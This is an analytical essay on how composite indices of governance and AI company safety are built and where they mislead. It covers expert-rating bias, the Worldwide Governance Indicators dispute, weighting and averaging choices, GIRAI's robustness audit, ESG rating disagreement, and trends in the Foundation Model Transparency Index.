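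The villagers were more likely to suspect corruption where more money was missing, and they could tell corruption in the road project from other corruption in the village. But the link between missing money and suspicion was weak. A 10 per cent increase in missing spending raised the probability that a villager reported any corruption by only 0.8 per cent.

Olken found a reason for this. Villagers noticed when officials overstated prices, which anyone who buys sand can check, but not when officials billed for more material than they used, which is how officials did most of their stealing. Perceptions were also biased. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption than people elsewhere, although less money was missing there.

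The study has limits as a guide to expert ratings. Villagers are not trained assessors, and random errors in the engineers' estimates would make the villagers' perceptions look less accurate than they are. But the villagers lived beside the road, and some had helped to build it. Few people who rate a country's institutions or an AI company's safety work have such a close view. The finding about quantities should worry these raters most, because people who want to hide something hide it where observers don't look. A company that wanted to cut corners on safety would have reason to start with systems it uses only internally, because outsiders know very little about them.

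### The dispute over the Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators raise the same problem for whole countries. Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi developed the method, which combines ratings from about 30 sources into six scores, including rule of law and control of corruption. The sources include commercial risk-rating firms, campaign groups, and surveys of companies and households.

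The method treats each source as a noisy signal of a country's true quality of governance. Source k's rating of country j is

rating = αₖ + βₖ × (gⱼ + εⱼₖ),

where gⱼ is the true quality, αₖ and βₖ adjust for the source's own scale, and εⱼₖ is its error. Sources with smaller errors get more weight. Nobody can observe the errors directly, so the model infers their size from how closely each source agrees with the others. This works if the errors are independent, but sources that copy one another get too much weight.

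In *Growth and Governance* (2007), Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank criticized the indicators, especially the score for government effectiveness. They argued that raters give a government credit for a booming economy, and presented evidence that recent growth improves later ratings. Surveys of managers also miss the firms that bad government has driven out of business. And people in business may call a government effective because they prefer its low taxes and light regulation. Similarly, a technology executive might rate an AI regulator as ineffective because it is strict.

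Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi replied in the same issue of the journal that Kurtz and Schrank had shown that such biases were possible, but not that they were large. They argued that growth and good ratings may go together because better government helps the economy. They also defended the use of perceptions, since corruption leaves few records, laws often differ from practice, and people decide whether to invest or complain based on what they believe. Elsewhere they tested for shared errors by comparing how closely expert sources agreed with each other and with surveys of firms. Experts who copied one another should agree much more with each other than with the firms, and the three reported little sign of this. The test is helpful but can't rule out shared errors, because managers and experts can read the same news.

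Melissa Thomas made a more basic objection in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (2010), arguing that the makers had never shown that the six scores measured the concepts they were named after. Without a clear definition of "rule of law" and a reason for assigning each survey question to it, the score is only a hypothesis about what the questions have in common. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi answered that construct validity is not a very useful test for concepts as broad as governance, and that Thomas had offered no evidence that the scores failed it.

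Thomas has the stronger argument, because people who create a measure should have to show that it measures what they say it does. Agreement among sources is evidence of reliability, but the sources may only be agreeing about a country's general reputation. Kaufmann and colleagues are right, though, that reading laws is no replacement for asking people how officials behave. The indicators are probably good enough for roughly dividing countries into well and badly governed ones, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a particular regulator does its job.

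The World Bank has since changed parts of the method. The traditional scores set the world average to zero every year, so a country that improved at the same pace as everyone else would show no progress. In 2025, the World Bank added scores from 0 to 100 that can be compared over time. It also publishes most of the underlying ratings, so critics can examine the sources one by one. But the indicators still summarize perceptions, and the new scale does not correct errors that most of the sources share.

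### What experts add, and how to correct their ratings

The case for relying on experts is strongest where a document is technically true but misleading. The AI Safety Index has several examples. A checklist would record that OpenAI and Google DeepMind hire outsiders to test their models, but the Index's expert panel noticed that the companies pay these testers, which limits their independence. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. xAI has published danger thresholds, but reviewers judged them non-binding in effect because no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about releasing the model.

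Experts can also recognise when evidence is relevant to a different question. Z.ai's technical report gives its GLM-5 model's score on a test of how well it finds software vulnerabilities. A researcher counting safety tests might have counted this as one. The institute's staff noted that Z.ai presented the result as a measure of ability and did not use it to assess risk.

Index makers can keep this advantage and still correct some of the errors. The most developed corrections come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that usually asks at least five experts to answer each question about a country. One expert may call a country's courts "mostly independent" while another calls the same courts "somewhat independent", because their standards differ. (People who answer trust surveys also have different standards.) An average of the experts' answers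 would therefore depend on how strict the experts are as well as on how independent the courts are.

V-Dem's statistical model separates the two. It assumes that each expert perceives the true state of the courts plus some error, then chooses the answer whose range contains that perceived value. Each expert has their own boundaries between answers. To estimate these boundaries, V-Dem asks many experts to rate more than one country and to rate short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone reads the same description, so differences in the answers must come from the raters. The model gives less weight to experts whose answers vary erratically, and V-Dem publishes a range of uncertainty around each score.

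The Future of Life Institute could borrow parts of this approach. Its reviewers already rate the same nine companies, and it could add two invented companies to the grading sheets to estimate how strict each reviewer is. With seven reviewers the estimates would be rough, but they would be useful in an index where reviewers grade different domains, because a strict reviewer who grades only one domain makes it look worse than the others.

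No such model can detect a mistake that all the experts make. If every rater overestimates a famous company, the model will produce a high score with a narrow range of uncertainty. If one expert disagrees and is right, the model may give that expert less weight. Only evidence from outside the panel, like Olken's road samples, can reveal an error the experts share.

### Old ratings in new AI indices

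Collecting new data in a hundred countries is expensive, so makers of AI indices often reuse existing scores. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, traced the data behind seven indices whose makers claimed to show how ready countries or cities were for AI. Three were older rankings of competitiveness, innovation and "talent". About 87 per cent of the data in those three came from the same ten organisations, and the World Economic Forum alone supplied 42 per cent.

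The newer AI indices mostly reused general indicators. Only 3 of the 42 indicators in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars it had, and how many AI research papers it produced. A ranking of cities by AI readiness had no AI-specific indicators and drew partly on the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which describe countries rather than cities. Tortoise's Global AI Index was the exception, since it took most of its data from companies and online platforms such as LinkedIn and GitHub.

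Erkkilä argues that this borrowing shapes what governments take AI policy to be. Because existing data mostly concern economic competitiveness, governments come to see AI policy as a race for skilled workers, data and innovation, and overlook regulation. In 2020 Oxford Insights did try out a separate score for responsible use of AI in 34 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom did poorly on it despite being among the leaders on readiness, so the readiness ranking was not a reliable sign of good oversight. The company left the responsible-use score out of the following year's index.

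Erkkilä's evidence concerns how index makers frame AI policy in their data and reports, and does not show that governments changed their policies as a result. Some later indices are also different. Most of GIRAI's score, for example, is based on evidence that its own researchers collected, although Adeleke and colleagues take the data on enabling conditions from other sources, including a rule of law indicator from the Worldwide Governance Indicators.

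That indicator makes up 3 per cent of a country's score before penalties, because it is one of two enabling conditions in one of five equal dimensions, and enabling conditions carry 30 per cent of the weight (0.3 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.03). This hardly matters on its own, but GIRAI also uses two V-Dem indices, on egalitarian democracy and on how far civil society can hold a government to account, and World Justice Project ratings on labour rights and access to information. Together these five indicators make up 12 per cent of the score, and all of them rest largely on the judgement of experts or survey respondents. V-Dem and the World Justice Project are also among the sources of the Worldwide Governance Indicators, so some of the same opinions enter GIRAI twice. A country with a good general reputation can therefore gain several points regardless of its AI policy.

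An index can borrow ratings from another index that has itself borrowed them. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of places that host no developer of the most advanced models but influence how others use those models. To check that their sample was varied, they scored every jurisdiction except the European Union on six equally weighted groups of measures. One group, on democracy and AI governance infrastructure, has up to seven components. Two record AI regulators and AI laws directly, and the other five are existing indices, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy's ratings, the IMF and Oxford Insights indices, and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which itself combines other organisations' ratings.

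Schwab and colleagues also read the rules, looking for provisions on assessing the risks of general-purpose AI, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. France came first in the overall ranking and Germany fifth, yet neither had a binding national AI law that imposed duties concerning general-purpose AI, although EU law applies in both. Brazil came twelfth and had three such laws in force. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the ranking predicts very little about the governance these jurisdictions produce.

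Part of the mismatch comes from including measures such as military spending, which nobody would expect to predict AI rules. But the group of measures on democracy and AI governance doesn't predict them any better. South Africa ranks ninth of 19 on this group, with 6.52 out of 10, yet it is the only jurisdiction in the study with no provisions in any of the four areas. Brazil ranks fifteenth, with 4.84.

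## How weights and averaging shape the rankings

Even if every indicator were accurate and every expert were right, the makers of an index would still have to put the indicators on one scale, weight them and average them. Two careful teams could make different choices at these steps and get different rankings from the same data. Recomputing an index with other reasonable choices helps show which of its conclusions depend on those choices rather than on the data.

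### Putting the indicators on one scale

Min-max normalisation gives the worst performer 0 and the best 100, so a company's score depends on who else is in the sample.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on an absolute scale, using 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Min-max normalisation would turn these scores into 100, 0 and 38, which would hide that the best framework got only about a third of the available marks.

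Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. If Anthropic did that, the normalised score of a company at the median would drop from 38 to 22, even though the median company's framework hadn't changed.

The main alternative is standardisation, which subtracts the average from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the values' spread. This gives every indicator the same spread. But the scores still depend on the sample, and the method can work badly when a few values are extreme. Index makers can also fix the top and bottom of the scale in advance.

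GIRAI combines two of these methods. Adeleke and colleagues use fixed limits for policy topics such as human oversight, so a country scores 100 only if it earns every available point. They use sample limits for statistics from other organisations, so a country can get 100 for affordable mobile devices by being the best of the 135 countries.

### Two kinds of average

The usual weighted average, or arithmetic mean, multiplies each normalised score by its weight and adds up the results. The weighted geometric mean instead raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For scores x₁ to xₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, it is

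G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ.

Suppose a country scores 90 for its AI laws and 10 for enforcing them, with equal weights. Its arithmetic mean is 50, the same as that of a country with 50 on both. Its geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, while the other country's is still 50. Ten more points for either laws or enforcement would raise the first country's arithmetic mean to 55. Its geometric mean would rise to about 42 if the extra points were for enforcement, but only to about 32 if they were for laws.

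In an arithmetic mean, a gain on one indicator can fully offset a loss on another, at a rate set by the ratio of their weights. In GIRAI, a country's policies on human oversight of AI carry 2.4 per cent of the weight before penalties, because policy carries 60 per cent and human oversight is one of five policy topics in one of five dimensions (0.6 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.024). A statistic on general skills and literacy carries 3 per cent, as one of two enabling conditions in its dimension (0.3 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.03). A country can therefore offset a 10-point loss on human oversight with an 8-point gain on skills and literacy.

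Probably nobody intended that exchange rate. For the first edition of GIRAI, the core team divided 100 points among the pillars according to criteria such as relevance and data quality, and the current pillar weights build on that exercise. The weights of single topics result from giving every dimension the same weight, however many topics it contains. Gender equality is one of two policy topics in its dimension, so it has a weight of 6 per cent, two and a half times that of human oversight.

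Whether a high score on one indicator should make up for a low score on another depends on what the indicators measure. Gisselquist notes that someone could consider security so important that a country without it should get 0 for governance, whatever else its government does well. Binding rules depend on enforcement in a similar way, since a law can't do much if nobody applies it and companies ignore it. An arithmetic mean would still give a country credit for such a law, while a geometric mean would remove nearly all of that credit.

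But a geometric mean is 0 whenever any component is 0, and a 0 in an AI index often means only that researchers found no public evidence. A single missing document could therefore reduce a country's whole score to 0. Min-max normalisation makes the problem worse because it always gives the lowest-scoring country a 0, even if that country performs quite well. A geometric mean of laws and enforcement would be a better model of oversight than an arithmetic mean, but it needs better evidence on enforcement than most AI indices have.

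### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Indicators with equal weights often don't matter equally to a ranking, though readers will probably assume they do. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) showed that an indicator's influence also depends on how much its scores vary and how closely they follow the scores on other indicators.

Their example is a university dean who rates staff by averaging scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three scores are unrelated and the publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78 per cent of the variation in the final ratings. Teaching and administration account for less than 2 per cent each, despite the equal weights.

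Standardising the scores removes that problem but not the effect of correlation. Suppose all three now have a variance of 1, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are uncorrelated with either. The sum of the three has a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. Publications have a covariance of 1 with that sum, while teaching has a covariance of 1.7, which is its own variance of 1 plus its covariance of 0.7 with administration. The squared correlation with the final rating is 1² ÷ 4.4 = 0.23 for publications and 1.7² ÷ 4.4 = 0.66 for teaching. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

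Paruolo and his co-authors measure influence with a ratio that also works when the relation is not a straight line:

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] ÷ V(y).

Here y is the final score, V is variance, and E(y | xᵢ) is the average final score among those with a given value of indicator i. Sᵢ is the share of the variation in final scores that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same value of that indicator. If the relation between the indicator and the final score is a straight line, Sᵢ equals their squared correlation.

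Paruolo and colleagues compared weights with actual influence in six well-known indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, but all four indicators had about the same influence. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, yet holding one constant would have reduced the variation in scores by 67 per cent and holding the other constant by only 9 per cent. The makers often couldn't have corrected such mismatches by choosing better weights. For four of the five indices tested for this, matching influence to the stated importance would have required a negative weight on at least one indicator.

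GIRAI has a milder version of the problem. In its ethics and sustainability dimension, policies on fairness and policies on environmental impact have equal weights, but fairness has a correlation of 0.93 with the dimension's score and environmental impact has a correlation of 0.70. Squaring these figures gives 0.86 and 0.49, so fairness has nearly twice the influence. Adeleke and colleagues considered giving fairness less weight and environmental impact more, but kept equal weights because they are simpler and easier to explain.

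That was a reasonable decision, since weight and influence have different uses. A government deciding what to improve needs to know an indicator's weight, which determines how many points an improvement will earn, while a reader trying to understand why one country outranks another needs to know its influence. High influence is not always a defect, because indicators that measure parts of the same thing should be correlated. But when index makers publish only the weights, readers have to guess the influence and will often guess wrong.

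### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally when calculating a company's overall score. It publishes the domain results only as letter grades, but anyone can convert these to numbers (B is 3.0, C is 2.0 and D is 1.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3) and average them in other ways.

Alibaba Cloud's letter grades average (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 0.68. Z.ai has the same grades except for an F in governance, so its average is 0.57. The table's last column is the geometric mean calculated by adding 1 to every grade first and subtracting 1 afterwards, so that an F no longer makes the whole score zero.

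| Company | Published score | Average of letters | Geometric mean | Shifted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.90 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.58 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.19 |
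| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 |

Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in the published ranking but behind it on letter grades. The published ranking uses more information, because the institute rounds domain scores down to the nearest letter, and Z.ai must have scored slightly higher in some of the domains where the two companies' letters are equal. But if five reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer who raised a company from D to D+ would add 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01 to its overall score. A lead this small doesn't show that Z.ai is safer than Alibaba Cloud.

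The plain geometric mean gives 0 to six of the nine companies, because each has at least one F. Meta scores 0 because of its F in existential safety, despite passing grades in the other five domains. Someone who thinks a company without a plan for controlling very powerful AI deserves no credit for anything else might accept that result. An F covers every score below 0.7, however, so it need not mean 0. Mistral's published score of 0.33 implies a total of about 2 points across the six domains. Its D- in information sharing can account for less than 1 of them, so the rest must come from the other five domains, all graded F. The plain geometric mean ignores those points, so the shifted version is a fairer test.

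The lead of the top three is much more secure. Google DeepMind, the lowest of them, has a better letter grade than each of the other six companies in every domain, so no choice of weights, and no averaging method that gives better grades higher scores, could put any of the six ahead of it. Similarly, no method that uses only the letter grades could move Mistral out of last place, though it might tie with others there.

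The order within the top three is almost as firm. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's. But the institute reports that OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment before rounding, so putting almost all the weight on that domain would rank OpenAI first.

Lower in the ranking, the order depends more on how much weight a reader gives to current harms. Meta has a D- in that domain, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a C-. Going by the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms carried more than about 39 per cent of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally. Dropping current harms would move xAI from seventh place to fifth. There are reasons for either choice. A consumer group might care mostly about harm to users today, and the institute itself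 concedes that the domain relies heavily on benchmarks.

The grades also show that a domain's weight can differ from its influence on the ranking. Existential safety carries a sixth of the weight, but its letters range only from F to D+, so it contributes 9 per cent of the distance between Anthropic and Mistral on the letter averages, compared with 21 per cent for governance. Existential safety still follows the ranking closely, because the companies that lead in it also lead in other domains. Its squared correlation with the letter averages is 0.90, compared with 0.67 for current harms, which has a much wider spread of grades. With only nine companies, these figures describe only this edition.

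### GIRAI's robustness audit

GIRAI's makers have published a far more thorough test of their ranking than the Future of Life Institute has of its own. Adeleke and colleagues' account of the method includes a statistical "pre-audit," in which the auditors computed the ranking in 47 ways and compared the results.

Forty-two of the 47 rankings come from combining seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights (the official ones, equal ones and random ones within set limits) and two kinds of average for the pillars. The other five use only the order of the countries, not the size of the gaps between them. One of these, the Borda method, gives a country points on each indicator for every country it beats. Another, the Copeland rule, compares countries two at a time and gives each the weights of the pillars where it leads.

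The auditors then reported a rank interval for each country, which is the range of ranks the country takes under different methods. The published intervals use only 15 of the 47 methods, those that combine one of five "linear" normalisations with an arithmetic mean. The auditors also dropped each country's highest and lowest ranks, which left 13 ranks per country.

| Country | Official rank | Rank interval |
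|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| Italy | 2 | 2–3 |
| Germany | 6 | 6–8 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| Israel | 41 | 28–52 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102–131 |
| Afghanistan | 134 | 133–134 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 |

The top and bottom of the ranking are very stable, because a country with strong evidence on nearly every topic scores well under any weights and one with almost no evidence scores badly. In the middle, many countries have similar scores but different strengths, so changing the weights can move them a long way. Under the linear models, 65.2 per cent of countries move ten places or fewer, so about a third move more. These percentages closely match the widths of the published intervals, which suggests that the percentages already exclude each country's most extreme results.

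China's interval is the widest, at 32 places. Its official rank is close to its best under any of the 13 methods, while South Africa's is close to its worst. The official method puts China 35 places ahead, but the two intervals overlap between 48th and 72nd place. A 35-place gap is therefore poor evidence of a large difference in governance, although the overlap does not prove that any single method ranks South Africa above China, because China's worst rank and South Africa's best may come from different methods.

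Adeleke and colleagues say that weighting the three pillars equally has a significant effect on a handful of countries. The weight on civil society may explain much of this, because it rises from 10 per cent in the official index to a third. The change would favour countries with a lot of civil society activity and few policies over countries with the opposite profile.

The auditors also removed one indicator at a time from the official index. Removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources changed the ranks most. Countries moved 34 places in total, counting moves both up and down, compared with 30 for policies on cultural and linguistic diversity and 24 for access to redress. Across 135 countries, 34 places is an average of only about a quarter of a place each, so no single indicator has much effect on the ranking as a whole. Low-carbon electricity probably has the largest effect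 because it is only weakly related to the rest of the index. Its correlation with the rule of law, for example, is 0.14. It adds information about electricity generation that no other indicator supplies, but this information can't be used to judge whether anyone oversees AI.

### Should the intervals leave out the other methods?

The ranks changed most when the auditors used geometric means or the Copeland rule, which are among the methods the published intervals leave out. Adeleke and colleagues say these methods were left out because the linear models keep the index's structure and weights, and show uncertainty in a way that is easier to interpret and closer to the choices GIRAI made.

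Leaving out some of the methods is justified. A ranking based on each country's median rank across the indicators does not use the pillars, so it tests a different index from the one the makers designed. The Borda and Copeland methods treat a lead of 1 point the same as a lead of 50, which discards data that the researchers worked hard to collect.

The case for leaving out the geometric means is much weaker. They use the same pillars, and some also use the official weights. They change compensation, which is one of the most debatable choices in the index. Adeleke and colleagues argue that compensation is vital in such a young field, where many countries still have zeros. That is a sensible reason to use an arithmetic mean for the official score. But a measure of uncertainty should show how the ranks change for readers who reject that reasoning, and an interval that excludes a method partly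 because it changes the ranks will look too narrow.

The auditors had also already softened the effect of zeros. They added 50 to every pillar score before taking the geometric mean and subtracted 50 afterwards. Take an invented country with 60 for policy, 0 for civil society and 50 for enabling conditions. With the official weights, its arithmetic mean is 51. A plain geometric mean would be 0, but the auditors' version is

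110^0.6 × 50^0.1 × 100^0.3 − 50 ≈ 49.

A loss of 2 points is a mild penalty for having no civil society engagement. With equal weights the loss would be about 5 points, from 37 to 32. If such mild penalties move many countries many places, the middle of the ranking is fragile, and users should know that. GIRAI could publish two intervals for every country, one for the linear models and one that also includes the geometric means.

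Even an interval based on all 47 methods would understate the uncertainty, because every method starts from the same coded evidence. If a researcher missed an important law, the country would lose points under every method. To test the estimates that fill gaps in the outside statistics, the auditors replaced them with zeros. Most countries' ranks barely changed, but Antigua and Barbuda and the State of Palestine shifted by ten places or more. The auditors did not test the rule that turns laws and initiatives into points, although it sets how much a binding law counts compared with a workshop.

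### How independent was the audit?

Adeleke and colleagues call the pre-audit independent but don't say who carried it out. They say it used an adapted version of the COIN tool, a spreadsheet-based program that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed for checking composite indices. Use of the tool doesn't mean that the centre's staff examined the index. Daniela Benavente, who co-authored GIRAI's method, also co-wrote the tool's user guide. This suggests that the team had expertise in such tests, but it also makes it possible that a member of the team ran the audit.

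Self-testing is still far better than no testing. Some of the published results reflect poorly on GIRAI, such as China's wide interval and the finding that low-carbon electricity moves the ranks more than any topic of AI policy. Adeleke and colleagues have also released the survey data and the scoring script, so an outsider could repeat most of the work. The calculations may well be correct even if no outsider did them. But choosing which methods to leave out of the intervals required judgement, and an outside auditor might have been stricter about that choice.

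Gisselquist's experience is a better model. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre analysed the 2008 edition of the African governance index she co-wrote and published their findings under their own names. Paruolo and colleagues later used the same edition as one of their six cases and found that the rule of law and corruption component had more influence than its equal weight implied.

### When different raters score the same companies

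Recomputing one index shows how much its weights and averaging affect the rankings, but not how far another team would have agreed about what to measure or how to measure it. The best evidence on agreement between teams comes from ESG ratings, which investors use to choose shares based on companies' environmental, social and governance conduct.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six major ESG rating agencies on the same 924 companies. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, and the lowest was 0.38. For governance ratings alone, the average was 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Berg and his co-authors say credit ratings agree more because creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, and because companies' financial reports follow mature standards. AI oversight has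 neither advantage, and Levy Yeyati's average correlation of 0.47 among AI indices is close to the ESG average of 0.54.

To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted all 709 of their indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores, and could reproduce the original ratings with an accuracy of 79 to 99 per cent. This let them split the disagreement into three parts:

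- Scope, where one agency covers a subject that another leaves out, accounted for 38 per cent.
- Measurement, where agencies cover the same subject with different indicators, accounted for 56 per cent.
- Weight, where agencies differ about how important a subject is, accounted for 6 per cent.

One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover, for example, while another counts lawsuits by employees. The two could then reach opposite conclusions about a company even if they gave labour practices the same weight. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. After allowing for the company and the category, the identity of the rating agency explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores.

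The split depends partly on how broad the categories are. Staff turnover and lawsuits, for example, are arguably different subjects, and treating them separately would move some of the disagreement from measurement to scope. The researchers admit that if they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. But another set of categories, from an accounting standards body, gave similar results, and the small share attributed to weights does not depend much on the choice of categories.

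If AI indices resemble ESG ratings, a robustness audit that changes only the weights and formulas tests one of the smaller sources of disagreement. Most of the uncertainty would come from how indicators are chosen and coded, which GIRAI's audit did not vary. The comparison is imperfect because the audit's switch to equal weights is a far bigger change than most disagreements between professional raters would probably produce. Even so, the choice and coding of indicators may matter more than whether civil society gets a weight of 10 or 20 per cent.

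Direct comparisons of AI company ratings are rare, but Stelling and colleagues provide a small one. They gave Meta's safety framework 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, and the AI Safety Index also put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since they assessed only the published frameworks while the other two also covered what companies do.

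The grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index support that explanation. Google DeepMind has a C for safety frameworks and Meta has a C-, the smallest possible difference between two grades. In the other five domains, Google DeepMind leads by an average of about one full grade. So the raters largely agree about how the two frameworks compare, but looking only at the frameworks would mislead a user who wants to know which company is safer.

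That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, and also used SaferAI's evidence. The institute's reviewers chose their own grades, but they were largely looking at the same material in the same categories. A stronger test would compare two teams that collected their evidence separately and published a score for every indicator. Stelling and colleagues published a score, quotations and reasons for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, but the AI Safety Index can't be used for this comparison because its reviewers grade whole domains rather than individual indicators.

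## How companies and governments respond to being scored

Companies and governments would react to their scores even if every team of raters agreed on them. Suppose an index starts to award a point for having a published whistleblowing policy, and four companies each gain that point. A user who sees only the point can't tell what each company did to get it. One writes a policy and begins to investigate complaints properly, which is a real improvement. Another publishes a good internal policy it has had for years. A third copies a template and goes on ignoring complaints, so its change is cosmetic. The fourth persuades the scorers that its old code of conduct already counts, which changes only the scoring.

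### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose that, in the whistleblowing example, four out of ten companies investigate complaints properly. Before the index exists, four companies publish a policy, and three of those investigate properly, so a company with a policy has a 75 per cent chance of doing so. Once the index awards a point for a policy, all ten companies publish one. The same four still investigate properly, so the chance falls to 40 per cent. No company treats its employees worse than before, but having a policy no longer helps identify the companies that investigate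 properly.

Goodhart's law most directly describes cosmetic change. It can also apply when companies publish what they already do, if readers had taken publication as a sign of unusual care. Pressure on the scorer is a separate problem because it distorts the measurement even when the indicator still closely tracks the practice. Strathern's wording is too strong for indicators that are hard to satisfy without doing the work, such as a completed outside audit, which requires a company to let the auditors in.

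### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index record how companies took part in the scoring. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. For the first edition, in October 2023, the index's team searched public documents, and Stanford CRFM let the companies respond before publication. The average score was 37.

For the next edition, the team kept the same indicators but asked companies to write reports on their own practices. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covers the 14 developers that agreed, whose average score was 58. They each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score fell to 41 in the third edition, but the team had replaced most of the indicators and scored a different group of companies.

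*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that transparency has declined after improving in 2024. Six companies appear in all three editions, and comparing only those six removes the effect of changes in which companies are scored.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
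| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| **Average of these six** | **36** | **54** | **43** |
| **Average of all companies in the edition** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

(Wan and colleagues' paper also gives lower 2025 scores in places, 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the figures in the table fit its overall average of 40.69.)

The six companies gained an average of 18 points in 2024, so most of the 21-point rise did not come from changes in which companies were scored. AI21 Labs and Amazon accounted for nearly three quarters of the six companies' gain, and OpenAI gained one point. About half of AI21 Labs' points came from new information.

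Much of this was disclosure of what companies already did. Several said for the first time, for example, that they used no human labour to create training data, and others explained how they enforced their usage policies. That is a success for a transparency index, because the public learned something new, but it doesn't show that any company handled data or misuse better than before.

Some of the rise may also come from better searching. In 2025 the team tested an AI agent against its own researchers on six companies that had not written reports. On average, the agent missed information that the researchers found on 8 indicators per company, but found information they had missed on 13. Not all of this extra information earns points, but the 2023 team, which had neither an agent nor company reports, probably overlooked documents that were already public.

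### Why the average fell in 2025

Most of the 17-point fall comes from the change in membership, and only about 6 points come from the nine developers that were in both editions. Removing the five developers that dropped out lowers the 2024 average from 58 to 55. The average for the nine that stayed fell from 55 to 49, and adding the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) lowers it to 41.

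Even those 6 points partly reflect a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024, but the team had to write theirs in 2025. Among the seven companies that wrote their own in both years, the average fell only from 56 to 54. Individual scores changed much more. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14. The median fell from 56 to 41, so the typical company in this group did score much lower.

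It is hard to say how much of that drop reflects lost transparency, because the indicators changed and a company that disclosed the same facts in both years could have scored higher or lower. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were unchanged, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. For example, a company can now earn a point by explaining that its cloud provider holds the information and naming that provider.

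Individual disclosures are better evidence of decline than the average score. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the energy used in training. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, partly because its flagship model was now closed. However, the index scores only one model per company, so the fall reflects that model more than Mistral's releases as a whole.

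So most of the 2024 rise came from new disclosures that the index prompted. The 2025 fall was mostly due to a change in which companies were scored, although several large companies also began to withhold more information. Comparing the two years properly would require averaging only the nine unchanged indicators or rescoring the 2024 reports under the new rules.

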